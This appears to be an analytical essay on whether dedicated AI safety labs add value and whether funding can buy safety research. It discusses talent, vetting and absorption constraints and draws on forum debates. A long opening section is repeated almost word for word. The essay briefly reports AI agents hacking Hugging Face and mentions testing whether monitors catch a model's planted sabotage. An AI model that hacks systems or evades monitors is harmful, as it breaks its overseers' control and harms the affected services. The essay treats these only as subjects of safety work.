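# Do dedicated AI safety labs add value, and can money alone produce safety research?

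## What a safety lab is and how its value can be judged

AI safety research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend, and how to detect and contain those that do not. Most of it is technical. Alignment researchers try to make a system pursue the goals its makers intended. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a trained network. Others develop tests and restraints for systems whose goals are uncertain. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly survey of the field's donors and organisations, Campos and Schiff distinguish AI safety from the wider study of AI ethics by its concern with catastrophes, including human extinction.

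A safety lab is any group founded mainly to do AI safety research. The oldest well-known one dates from 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky started what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It first aimed to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, and turned to the dangers only in 2005. For years the field had little money. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an overview from August 2015, gives the yearly budgets of the two main institutes, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, as about $1 million each. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, committed $351 million to AI safety in 2025 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. A commitment may cover several years of spending, unlike a yearly budget, but that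 doesn't account for so large an increase.

So it now matters a good deal whether safety labs produce research that would not otherwise exist, and whether more money reliably produces more of it.

### Four kinds of lab, and why anyone founds one

Labs differ mainly in who employs the researchers. Resolution, a nonprofit in Berkeley announced in June 2026, wants to combine mathematical theory with experiments and hand much of the work to AI systems. It hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. University labs include the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It opened with a five-year grant of $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy, which explains its decision in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016). Companies also have safety teams. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano each led OpenAI's before leaving, Amodei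 to start Anthropic, a rival developer, and Christiano to start a nonprofit. Britain's government has the AI Security Institute, which employs researchers and also funds outside ones. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, the government funds outside research to protect the public and to remove an obstacle to the adoption of AI.

People move easily between these kinds of organization. All seven of Resolution's named founders came from either the British institute or Timaeus, another safety nonprofit, and this matters for judging what Resolution adds.

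A donor who wants safety research can fund existing researchers instead of founding a lab. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that passed the money on to researchers, many of whom already had posts. Existing researchers already have offices, students and reputations, and paying them is quick. A lab is therefore worth founding only if it provides something that a grant to a busy professor does not.

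The most obvious thing a dedicated lab may add is full-time attention. A professor with a safety grant still has courses to teach and other projects to finish. Open Philanthropy observed in its 2015 overview that AI safety got very little attention from dedicated researchers, and that very little of that attention came from people with real expertise in machine learning.

A lab also gives researchers colleagues. Resolution's founders argue that if separate groups trade ideas every six months, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives in a few years, the groups will get only a handful of exchanges. *There should be more AI safety orgs* argues more modestly that people work better in a team than alone on a personal grant, and that many of them strongly prefer the stability. Both arguments come from advocates of new labs, and neither comes with measurements.

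Open Philanthropy funded the Berkeley centre mainly because it expected an academic centre to help establish safety research as a field and make it easier for researchers to learn about the topic and work on it. This kind of spending, called field-building, is meant to create a lasting community of researchers, whatever any one project finds. The grant was renewed in 2021 and rose to $11,955,246 over five years, for research and student training (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, 2021).

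Resolution's founders add a newer reason, which is that AI companies may share their strongest models only with outsiders who can keep them secure. That security is too expensive for a group of five, but a large organisation can afford it.

### Value added

The value a lab adds is what it produces minus what the same people and money would have produced without it. The second quantity is hard to estimate. Campos and Schiff give the example of Alice, a researcher who receives a grant. If she hadn't received it, the money might have gone to someone else, or she might have worked on something better or worse. If ten other teams were pursuing the same result, her finding it first may have changed very little.

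Suppose a lab employs 20 people at $300,000 each, including salary and all other expenses, so that it costs $6 million a year. If 12 of them would have done safety research anyway, at a university or another lab, then the lab has added eight researchers to the field, at a cost of $750,000 each a year.

That figure assumes that the other 12 do no better work at the lab than they would have done elsewhere. If the lab raises their output by a fraction *g*, it has added the equivalent of 8 + 12*g* researchers, and the cost of each is

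$6,000,000 ÷ (8 + 12*g*).

A gain of 25 per cent brings the cost down to about $545,000. The lab would have to double the output of all 12 to bring it back to $300,000. *g* can also be negative if meetings and management take up too much working time.

The $750,000 figure may overstate the cost of each extra researcher, because somebody would have paid the 12 had they stayed where they were. If that was another safety funder, it now has $3.6 million free. If it spends the money on 12 equally good people whom the field would not otherwise have had, the field has paid $300,000 for each extra researcher. If it can't find such people, the money goes unspent and $750,000 is the right figure. Whether the lab is good value therefore depends on whether the field is short of money or of good researchers.

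Resolution is a real example of the problem. Its seven founders all belong with the 12, so by headcount they add no value. Any value they add must come from working better together, from computing power, or from later hires who are new to the subject. But the founders acknowledge that they may be recruiting the same scarce experienced people as everyone else, and they do not plan to take on beginners who need a lot of mentoring. If a lab hires a senior researcher away from a small group and the juniors left behind have nobody to supervise them, the field may lose more than one person's work.

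Value added can also be negative. Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI. Critics hold that the grant helped the company succeed and so hastened the dangers it was meant to reduce. Defenders answer that OpenAI would otherwise have raised funds slightly earlier or from others, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over the company's attention to safety. Both arguments depend on what would have happened without the grant, which nobody can observe.

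### What a field can be short of

A field is funding-constrained if more money would quickly yield more good research. It is talent-constrained if it has the money but lacks people able to do the work. *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, says a field lacks a given talent if one more paid worker with that talent would produce much more progress than extra funding equal to the worker's salary. Money can still buy progress in such a field, but slowly, through unusually high pay or years of training.

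One way to apply the test is to ask people in charge of research how much funding they would trade for a good researcher. When 80,000 Hours asked four professors of biomedical research how much annual funding they would give up for an especially good one, the lowest answer was about £100,000, and two professors named sums in the millions. This is weak evidence, because only four people answered a hypothetical question and their answers depend heavily on what "especially good" means. For AI safety in 2015, the charity relied on its knowledge of funders, some of them billionaires, who wanted to pay for safety research but saw too few people able to do it.

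80,000 Hours later thought the term "talent gap" had misled people. Its *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* argued that fields rarely lack talent in general but do lack particular skills, and that it helps to name those skills. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, reports that training programmes supply plenty of young technical researchers, but there is a shortage of senior people who can guide them. This matters for the invented lab because adding eight juniors is very different from adding eight research leaders.

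A field can have both money and able people and still be vetting-constrained, meaning that funders cannot judge people and proposals fast or well enough to spend what they have. In May 2026 a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving described AI safety this way in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. A new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and when the foundation hires one fewer grantmaker, that funding is usually delayed by another year.

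One reader found this hard to believe. He named five organisations that could each, in his view, put another $10 million to good use. He also pointed out that a smaller fund hires temporary evaluators who allocate millions after a month or two of study, and asked why vetting is so hard if that works. The grantmaker replied that some such organisations were waiting for review, and that others could do some good with more money but not enough to clear the foundation's bar. I think this shows that how "constrained" a funder is depends partly on its bar, since a lower bar requires less vetting but lets in weaker projects.

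## What a safety lab is and how its value can be judged

AI safety research studies how to build AI systems that do what people intend, and how to detect and contain those that don't. Most of it is technical. Some researchers work on alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intended. Others work on interpretability, which means trying to understand what goes on inside a trained network, or on tests and restraints for systems whose goals are uncertain. Campos and Schiff distinguish AI safety from the wider study of AI ethics by its concern with catastrophes, including human extinction, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly survey of the field's donors and organisations.

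A safety lab is any group founded mainly to do this research. One of the first was what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2000. It originally aimed to speed up the arrival of human-level AI and turned to the dangers only in 2005. For years there was little money in the subject. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an August 2015 overview by the large foundation Open Philanthropy, gives the yearly budgets of the two main institutes, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, as about $1 million each. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, committed $351 million to AI safety in 2025 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. A commitment may cover several years of spending, so these figures are not directly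 comparable with yearly budgets, but the growth is still enormous.

So it now matters a good deal whether safety labs produce research that would not otherwise exist, and whether more money reliably produces more of it.

### Four kinds of lab, and why anyone founds one

Labs differ mainly in who employs the researchers. Resolution, which its founders announced in June 2026, is a nonprofit with its main office in Berkeley. It wants to combine mathematical theory with experiments and hand much of the work to AI systems, and it hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is part of the University of California, Berkeley. It opened with a five-year grant of $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy, which explains the grant in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*. Companies also have safety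 teams. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano each led OpenAI's before Amodei left to start Anthropic, a rival developer, and Christiano left to start a nonprofit. The British government has the AI Security Institute, which employs researchers and also funds outside ones. The government funds outside research partly to protect the public and to remove an obstacle to the adoption of AI, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

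People move easily between these kinds of organization. All seven of Resolution's named founders came from either the British institute or Timaeus, another safety nonprofit, which matters when judging what Resolution adds.

A donor who wants safety research can fund existing researchers instead of founding a lab. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that passed the money on to researchers through a call for proposals. Established researchers already have offices, students and reputations, and paying them is quick. A lab is worth founding only if it supplies something that a grant to a busy professor does not.

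The most obvious thing a dedicated lab might add is full-time attention. A professor with a safety grant still has courses to teach and other projects to finish. In its 2015 overview, Open Philanthropy observed that AI safety got very little attention from dedicated researchers, and that very little of that attention came from people with real expertise in machine learning.

A lab also gives researchers colleagues. Resolution's founders argue that if separate groups trade ideas every six months, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives in a few years, the groups will get only a handful of exchanges. *There should be more AI safety orgs* argues more modestly that people work better in a team than alone on a personal grant, and that many of them strongly prefer the stability. Both arguments come from advocates of new labs, who offer no measurements to support them.

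Open Philanthropy funded the Berkeley centre mainly because it expected an academic centre to help establish safety research as a field and make it easier for researchers to learn about the topic and work on it. Such spending, known as field-building, is meant to create a lasting community of researchers, whatever any one project finds. The 2021 renewal was larger, at $11,955,246 over five years. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) gives the grant's purpose as more research and more student training.

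Resolution's founders add a newer reason, which is that AI companies may share their strongest models only with outsiders who can keep them secure, and a large organisation can afford that security but a group of five cannot.

### Value added

The value a lab adds is what it produces minus what the same people and money would have produced without it, which is hard to estimate. Campos and Schiff give the example of a researcher, Alice, who receives a grant. If she hadn't received it, the money might have gone to Bob, or Alice might have worked on something better or worse. If ten other teams are pursuing the same result, her finding it may have changed very little.

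Suppose a lab employs 20 people at a cost of $300,000 each, or $6 million a year in total, and 12 of them would have done safety research anyway, at a university or another lab. The lab has then added eight researchers to the field, at a cost of $750,000 each a year.

That figure assumes that the other 12 do no better work at the lab than they would have done elsewhere. If the lab raises their output by a fraction *g*, it has added the equivalent of 8 + 12*g* researchers, and the cost of each is

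$6,000,000 ÷ (8 + 12*g*).

A gain of 25 per cent brings the cost down to about $545,000. The lab would have to double the output of all 12 to get back to $300,000. *g* can also be negative if meetings and management take up too much of the week.

The $750,000 figure may be too high, because somebody else would have paid the 12 researchers if they had stayed where they were. If that was another safety funder, it now has $3.6 million to spend on other things. If it hires 12 equally good people who would not otherwise have joined the field, the field has gained 20 researchers for $6 million, or $300,000 each. If it can't find such people, the money goes unspent and $750,000 is the right figure. The same lab can therefore be good or poor value for money, depending on whether the field is short of funding or of good researchers.

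Resolution is a real example of the problem. Its seven founders all belong with the 12, so a headcount gives them a value added of zero. Any value they add has to come from working better together, from computing power, or from later hires who are new to the subject. The founders acknowledge that they may be recruiting the same scarce experienced people as everyone else, and they do not plan to take on beginners who need a lot of mentoring. When a lab hires a senior researcher away from a small group, the field may lose more than one person's work if the juniors who stay behind have nobody to supervise them.

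Value added can also be negative. Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, and critics say the grant helped the company succeed and so hastened the dangers Open Philanthropy was worried about. Defenders reply that OpenAI would otherwise have raised funds slightly earlier or from others, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over the company's attention to safety. Both sides' arguments depend on what would have happened without the grant, which nobody can observe.

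### What a field can be short of

A field is funding-constrained if more money would quickly yield more good research. It is talent-constrained if it has money but lacks people able to do the work. In *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours counts a field as lacking a given talent if one more paid worker with that talent would produce much more progress than extra funding equal to the worker's salary. Money can still buy progress in such a field, but slowly, through unusually high pay or years of training.

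One way to apply the test is to ask the people in charge what they would trade. 80,000 Hours asked four professors of biomedical research how much annual funding they would give up for an especially good researcher. The lowest answer was about £100,000, and two professors named sums in the millions. This is weak evidence, because only four people answered, the question was hypothetical, and the answers depend heavily on the researcher being "especially good". For AI safety in 2015, the charity relied on its knowledge of funders, some of them billionaires, who wanted to pay for safety research but saw too few people able to do it.

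80,000 Hours later decided that its own term had confused people. Its *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* explains that fields rarely lack talent in general but do lack particular skills, and that it helps to name them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, finds that training programmes deliver a good supply of young technical researchers, but that senior people who can guide them are in short supply. The value of adding eight people to the invented lab therefore depends heavily on whether they are juniors or research leaders.

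A field can have money and able people and still be vetting-constrained, meaning that funders cannot judge people and proposals fast or well enough to spend what they have. In May 2026, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving described AI safety this way in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. A new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and when the foundation hires one fewer grantmaker, that money usually goes unspent for another year.

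One reader doubted this, naming five organisations that could use an extra $10 million and pointing to a smaller fund whose temporary evaluators allocate millions after a month or two of study. The reader asked why vetting was so hard if that approach worked. The grantmaker replied that some good organisations were waiting for review, and that others could do some good with more money but not enough to clear the foundation's bar. The second answer partly concedes the objection, because a funder with a lower bar would need fewer grantmakers, though it would also fund weaker projects.

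Absorptive capacity is the amount of money a field can spend in a year before extra spending stops producing good work. In *The Absorption Problem*, the chief executive of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, warns against confusing it with the mere ability to spend. A museum endowment, for example, can take in any sum indefinitely. GiveDirectly grew from $40 million a year to about $250 million in 2020, and many of its staff burned out. A lab that grows sixfold in a year has the same trouble finding and managing people, even though research is different from handing out cash. Coefficient Giving seems to have planned for this in its $160 million grant to Resolution. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the grant depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the lab needs.

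Estimates for the field as a whole are only guesses. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a forecasting model, estimates that the field could responsibly use $0.92 billion in 2028, while donors might want to give $6.84 billion. The model starts from $0.22 billion in 2025, which looks low unless much of the $351 million that a single foundation committed that year was for later years.

### What counts as useful output

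The most familiar kind of output is findings that other researchers build on. Campos and Schiff point out that the field still uses concepts that MIRI and the Oxford institute emphasised early on, such as "corrigibility", roughly a system's readiness to let people correct it. Citations can partly track this influence, but they cannot show whether someone else would have had the same idea two years later, or whether a popular idea was a good one.

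A lab may also produce methods that developers adopt. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, played an important early role in establishing reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Adoption can be hard to trace because companies do not always disclose which methods they use. A method that makes a model follow instructions also makes it a better product, so companies had their own reasons to invent it. It may also speed up progress towards the systems that safety researchers fear.

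It is easy to count the people a programme has trained, but hard to tell how much difference the training made. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025) describes how a summer programme that some students ran as a side project received a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 and grew into MATS, now one of the field's main training schemes. But a programme that picks keen applicants will have graduates who stay in the field whether or not it taught them anything, and a funder looking back naturally remembers the grants that succeeded.

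Finally, a safety lab can give warnings that somebody acts on. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that in July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and that OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit safety lab, to help analyse the breach. OpenAI evidently wanted the lab's expertise. It is harder to see from outside whether OpenAI then behaved differently, and when a warning works, there is no disaster to point to. Environmental groups can measure carbon dioxide or water quality, but Campos and Schiff note that safety funders have no such measure and rely on indirect signs, which they interpret according to their own views of where the danger lies.

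### Five questions for any lab

Five questions about labs' circumstances help explain why one lab did well and another did not, which even a perfect count of their outputs would not show.

1. Did the lab have a leader with a research plan? Money can rent an office before anyone knows what to study. Coefficient Giving says that in its early years of funding safety it was short of strategic clarity as well as talent.

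2. Did it have able colleagues? This covers the senior people who can tell a promising idea from a dead end, and enough others to argue with them.

3. Did it have a way to test ideas? Resolution's founders want to check theory against experiment and experiment against theory, because each can catch false progress that the other lets through. Without some such check, a lab can be wrong for years and not find out.

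4. Did it have access to models and computing power? The leading companies hold the best models and can outspend everyone else on the machines to study them.

5. Was it free of its host? A company, a university or a ministry can redirect a lab or close it. Resolution's founders chose to stay outside the AI companies partly because, in their words, "We might need to yell", and partly because they think safety work inside those companies has narrowed to too few approaches. They do still have a paymaster: for now Coefficient Giving is their only funder.

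## The argument that money cannot buy talent or ideas, and the replies

Money can easily buy offices and computing power, but it is much less clear that it can buy a leader with a good research plan or colleagues who recognise a dead end. Many people in and around AI safety think it can't.

The argument that money cannot buy talent or ideas combines five claims. First, few people can do the work. Second, good ideas come unpredictably, so nobody can order them. Third, funders can't tell good research from research that only looks good. Fourth, people who come for the pay care less about the goal. Fifth, it may be too early for even able and committed people to make progress on the problem. A donor can accept some of these claims and reject the rest, and should spend accordingly. A shortage of able people is a reason to pay for training, but if it is too early to make progress, the donor has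 reason to save the money.

### Few people can do the work

Economists would put this claim in terms of the supply elasticity, the percentage by which the number of researchers rises when their pay rises by one per cent. Call it *e*. If *L* people are willing to do safety research at pay *w*, then *L* grows in proportion to w^e. The budget *B* is *w* times *L*, so it grows in proportion to w^(1 + e). Turned round, this means that pay grows as B^(1/(1 + e)), and the number of researchers as

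L ∝ B^(e/(1 + e)).

| Elasticity *e* | Extra researchers if the budget doubles | Rise in pay if the budget doubles | Budget needed to double the researchers | Cost of one more researcher if pay is $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26% | 59% | 8 times | $900,000 |
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 4 times | $600,000 |
| 2 | 59% | 26% | 2.8 times | $450,000 |

One more researcher costs so much because the field has to raise pay slightly to attract that person, and everyone already there gets the raise too. Taken literally, "money can't buy talent" means that *e* is zero and all of any budget increase goes to people already in the field. If any number of people would join at current pay, doubling the budget would double the number of researchers.

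These values of *e* are illustrations, although economists have studied how much of a funding increase in other sciences ends up as pay. The formula ignores the time that training takes. A doctorate takes years, so *e* is probably small over one year and larger over ten. The formula also treats a beginner and a research leader as the same, and it assumes that the field hires everybody who is willing to work at the going rate, which may well be false.

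Marius Hobbhahn, who had just started a safety lab called Apollo Research, argued in September 2023 that this was false. Existing labs and training programmes were turning away many people who could do useful work, and he guessed that they outnumbered the available places by between 2 and 20 to one. The low figure counts people who could contribute within a month of starting, while the high one includes people who would need up to half a year and decent mentorship. If he was right, a funder could hire from this group without raising anyone's pay, and one more researcher would cost $300,000 whatever the value of *e*. But he admitted that he had no solid method and was relying on the applicants to his own lab and rejections he had seen elsewhere. As the founder of a new lab, he also had an obvious interest in the conclusion.

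A sceptic can accept that the queue exists but deny that it matters, because a handful of people may do most of the valuable research and already have jobs. Hobbhahn replied that nobody can predict who those people will be, that they get more done with a team around them, and that the same reasoning would justify stopping at any size, whether 500 researchers or 10,000. The last point is weaker than it looks, because if labs hire roughly in order of ability, each further hire adds less than the one before. How much less depends on how well labs can judge ability in advance, and in a young field they probably judge it badly.

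In 2022, contributors to LessWrong, a forum where much early writing on AI safety appeared, urged MIRI to offer the mathematician Terence Tao $10 million. One replied that people had already offered a few leading researchers more than $500,000 a year, and that academics in machine learning were used to such offers and often refused them. For those individuals, *e* looks close to zero. However, this is hearsay about a few cases, and a lab can also fail to hire because it recruits poorly. A former MIRI employee who had shared responsibility for recruitment wrote that the institute put only half-hearted effort into it, mainly because it lacked strong management. A software engineer who had written about a problem MIRI wanted solved described waiting months for a reply, which was one dismissive sentence. An ordinary company hired the engineer in under a month.

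If the bar really is very high, though, that may be a reason to spend more on finding and training people who can meet it. Professional basketball teams are said to scout almost anyone over seven feet tall, and no safety funder searches for talent on that scale. In the formula, such spending raises the number of people available at every level of pay, so it can work even if *e* is small.

Contributors to a 2021 forum discussion suggested courses, textbooks, and paid placements at research organisations lasting two to five years, long enough for newcomers to produce work that is mainly their own. They explained that these were scarce because supervising a placement takes time from the host's own research, and researchers without a secure job had little reason to write a textbook when funders and employers would judge them on their research. A donor who wants more teaching therefore has to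 pay for it specifically rather than give a general research grant.

Paid work trials are a cheaper way to find people. The lab pays a candidate to do real work for weeks or months before deciding whether to hire them. Critics of MIRI's hiring complained in 2022 that outsiders had to spend months learning the subject unpaid with no promise of a job, a risk that ordinary employers take on when they hire promising people and train them. A trial moves that risk to the lab and lets in people who can't afford half a year without income. It is a good test of whether someone can run an experiment, but a poor test of whether they could lead a research programme, which is the scarcer skill.

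### Good ideas come unpredictably

dy, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do as much good as they can, imagines a donor who gives an institute $1 billion and the task of proving that P differs from NP. This famous conjecture, unproved when dy wrote, holds roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. dy doubts that the institute would succeed. Money worked for the moon landing and for nuclear weapons, but those were engineering. In mathematics, dy thinks, the ideas behind big advances tended to come by luck, from people with unusual insights that they may have picked up while thinking about something else.

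How far this applies to AI safety depends on how much of the work is like mathematics. Some of it is, since a researcher who wants a general theory of what makes an AI system's goals stable may need an idea that nobody can schedule. But a team that tests whether a monitoring system catches a misbehaving model can plan the work, divide it up and finish it faster with more engineers. One contributor to the 2022 argument about MIRI used the Manhattan Project to make the same distinction. Its physicists already had most of the theory they needed and faced a definite engineering problem, so the government could make progress by adding people.

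Unpredictability is also a weaker objection than it seems, because a funder can pay for many attempts. Suppose a team has a 2 per cent chance each year of finding a crucial idea. One team will probably find nothing in a decade, but ten teams have an 18 per cent chance in any one year, and 50 teams have a 64 per cent chance. These figures assume that the teams' chances are independent. If 50 teams read the same papers and apply to the same funder, their combined chance is closer to that of five independent teams, so the funder has to pay for variety as well as numbers. One contributor in 2021 thought the field had been bad at achieving variety, having put a lot of early effort into decision theory (the theory of rational choice), which then went out of fashion. The same person warned that a standard textbook could reduce variety further by giving every newcomer the same starting point, which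 weakens the case for courses.

Shane Legg had proposed something similar in 2009, shortly before he co-founded the AI company DeepMind. As he understood it, MIRI (then called the Singularity Institute) believed that only a centrally coordinated project with a provably correct design could be safe. Legg thought that relying on a single project would almost certainly fail. He wanted a parent organisation that worked like a venture capital firm, backing several promising teams, dropping those that made no progress and adding others with new ideas.

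Supporters of more safety labs can borrow this plan, but Legg's teams were going to build AI. Safety work would go on in the background until one team made serious progress, and then everyone would concentrate on making that team's design safe. Funders of safety research often can't tell which teams are failing, as investors in AI development can when a team's system doesn't work, and without that knowledge they would do no better than dropping teams at random.

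dy draws a further conclusion that counts against dedicated labs. If ideas can come from anywhere, then every AI researcher who knows about the problem and is free to publish may contribute one, and the field is larger than a list of safety staff suggests. Another forum user who had tried to count guessed that it might be anywhere from 1.1 times to twice as large as it looked. Even the higher figure leaves it small. The example of the billion-dollar institute has also aged, because AI systems now solve open problems in mathematics, and the institute could spend part of its billion on computing power.

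### Funders cannot tell good work from work that looks good

A funder with many able applicants still has to choose among them. In the 2021 discussion, one contributor argued that small grants to many teams were fine, but that very large sums would do damage. Funders reward what they can see, so if nobody knows what good safety research looks like, applicants will learn to imitate whatever funders already like. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being useful once people start aiming at it.

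Another contributor argued the opposite, that a shortage of money makes applicants try harder to please funders. Applicants learn from each rejection to guess what funders want, and a funder with less money rejects more of them. At the extreme, if everybody had a guaranteed income, nobody would need to impress a funder. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger probably depends on whether extra money goes to people who already want to work on the problem or attracts people who don't.

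Some people wanted funders to do much less vetting, because they expected a few projects to be excellent and researchers to forget the rest. But this requires researchers to recognise mediocre work. Safety researchers were relying partly on forum votes and praise from prominent colleagues to judge work, and an ambitious applicant can court both.

The most detailed version of this worry is in the comments on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a forum post from July 2023. One commenter would rather have no funding than public funding. Another asked how $100 billion a year for alignment could lead to less progress, since even a horribly inefficient system achieves more than a few pure-hearted amateurs. This commenter argued that 300 perfectly coordinated cancer researchers would produce far less than the wasteful field that exists. The first commenter answered that so much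 government money would bring a flood of projects that were about alignment in name only. The people running them would soon make up more than 90 per cent of the field, and would then decide which results counted as successes and, later, who got the grants. The few who understood the real problem would have to trick the system into supporting them. The commenter thought cancer research had wasted a lot of money in this way but still makes progress because clinical trials eventually show which treatments work, a check that alignment lacks.

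One reply was that the trouble comes from the amount of money, public or private, and the difficulty of the science, and that alignment had fewer researchers than linguistics, itself a fairly small subject. That seems right for 2023, when nobody was offering $100 billion.

The claim is strongest for research that has no test. If a lab says that its monitor catches sabotage, a funder can pay another lab to plant some and count how much gets through. A funder has much less to go on if a theorist offers a framework whose value will show only when much more capable systems exist. One contributor suggested a tournament for such ideas. In each round, one person would defend a proposal and another would try to break it in front of a judge. The strongest players would advance until only the best proposals and the hardest objections were left. This would remove proposals with errors that a clever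 opponent can find quickly, but it would not reveal an assumption that the proposer, opponent and judge all share.

### People drawn by pay care less about the goal

dy has a bad feeling about labs in the world's most expensive cities that start from what a researcher could earn at Google and take off a discount. Doctoral students and junior researchers, who in dy's view make most of the important advances in universities, work for far less, largely for the prestige of discovery. Instead of hiring some number of people at a given salary, dy suggests, a lab could hire twice as many at half of it. Whether the best people accept depends more on how helpful they expect their surroundings to be, and on how prestigious the place seems.

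A lab with a fixed budget could afford twice as many people at half the pay, but they might not come. By the formula above, halving pay cuts the supply of researchers to 71 per cent of its former level if *e* is 0.5, and to 25 per cent if *e* is 2. The proposal works only if pay hardly matters or if something else makes up for the cut. Location might, since dy would let people work from India or from parts of Europe, where half a Californian salary is generous and where some researchers would prefer to stay. The professors who turned down $500,000 a year also support dy's case, since they evidently valued something at their universities more than the money.

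The forum arguments contain no evidence on whether well-paid people do worse research. The worry makes most sense where nobody can measure the work. A bank can hire people who care only about money because it can see whether they make a profit. If a safety lab can't tell whether its researchers are making progress, it has to trust them to abandon a project that is publishable but useless, and somebody who came for the salary has less reason to do that. So this objection depends largely on the previous one, and gets weaker wherever labs find good ways to measure progress. One participant in the MIRI discussion noted that intelligence agencies and defence contractors have long hired people to do important secret work. Another replied that such employers don't know how to make people who came for the money care about anything else.

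A contributor in 2021 thought that simply requiring a pay cut would keep most opportunists out. But it would keep others out too. Hobbhahn observed that hardly anyone with a family or an established career would risk doing independent research on short grants, and he had the impression that women avoided it more than men. People who accept low pay may be devoted to the cause, or they may just be young, single or rich. One person who replied to dy thought that salaries roughly track skill, and that getting the most competent people mattered far more than how the salaries looked.

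### The problem is not yet ripe

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, objected to the research itself, because he thought nobody could work productively on making a human-level system safe without knowing what one would look like. According to *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017), he expected machines as intelligent as people to arrive eventually, but thought they would require many breakthroughs and not just scaled-up versions of existing methods. He had found deep learning, the training of large neural networks, more brittle than he expected, since many published results held only when a number of settings were just right.

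Littman also complained that people worried about AI were making deductions that were consistent with each other but that nobody tested against the world. He argued that if we can't tell whether something is progress, it probably isn't. He gave MIRI's work as an example, though he didn't want to single it out. He liked research on specifying what people want from a machine, and worked on it himself, but he valued it for its present uses.

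The economist Robin Hanson put the same objection in terms of timing. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that AI would be a large part of the world once it arrived and would then deserve a fair amount of effort, but that it was probably not yet the right time for whatever effort people were making.

Legg partly agreed with them in 2011. He saw a chicken-and-egg problem, because researchers did not agree on what intelligence is or how a human-level system would work, and so could hardly say how to make one safe. He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying, but that abstract analysis would be shaky until people had a concrete understanding of such a system. Yet he also gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028, which left much less time to wait for that understanding than if human-level AI were nowhere in sight.

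Much of this objection no longer applies. Large neural networks have advanced much further than Littman expected, and researchers can now test their ideas on capable systems. Hobbhahn said in 2023 that work on existing models was already giving useful feedback, and he named interpretability and testing models for dangerous abilities as obvious examples. A narrower doubt remains about whether lessons from today's systems will hold for much more capable ones.

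Hobbhahn had met people who wanted to save most of the money for the last years before very powerful AI. He answered that even a funder who meant to spend more than half the budget in the final year would need people to fund, and those people would first need jobs where they could learn. This assumes that their skills will carry over. If the final problem looks nothing like today's, ten years of practice may help little, and a version of Littman's point still applies.

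### What the shortage was thought to be, from 2011 to 2026

Alexander Kruel, a blogger who wrote as XiXiDu, interviewed researchers by email between 2011 and 2013. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) collects the interviews. In several early rounds, he asked how much money was needed to reduce the risks from AI, with five possible answers ranging from "less" to "vastly more".

Legg answered "much more", but wrote that simply throwing money at the problem was unlikely to help much and might even make things worse. He thought the biggest obstacle was cultural, and that serious study would stay on the fringe until people believed human-level AI could arrive in their lifetimes. Abram Demski, then a doctoral student in computer science, wanted half of the military budget to go to AI research in general and said safety's share should be moderately larger, since almost nobody was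 working on it. He called himself a biased authority. The robotics researcher Brandon Rohrer wrote "no more". Pat Hayes, a veteran of the field, thought the idea of AI causing human extinction was ludicrous.

The historian Richard Carrier estimated that a single expert with real power to impose safeguards on Siri, Apple's voice assistant, would cost no more than $250,000 a year, and he thought one such expert would be enough for now. He also wanted much more research into human moral judgement, which he considered valuable in itself.

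These interviews are a poor survey. Many of the people Kruel wrote to declined, and one reader pointed out that the scale had three options for more money and only one for less. The later list of questions omits money. Most of the answers also depend on whether the person believed in the danger, so they are weak evidence about whether money could reduce it. Legg is the exception, because he thought the danger was the greatest of the century and the funding far too small, but still doubted that funding was what the field lacked.

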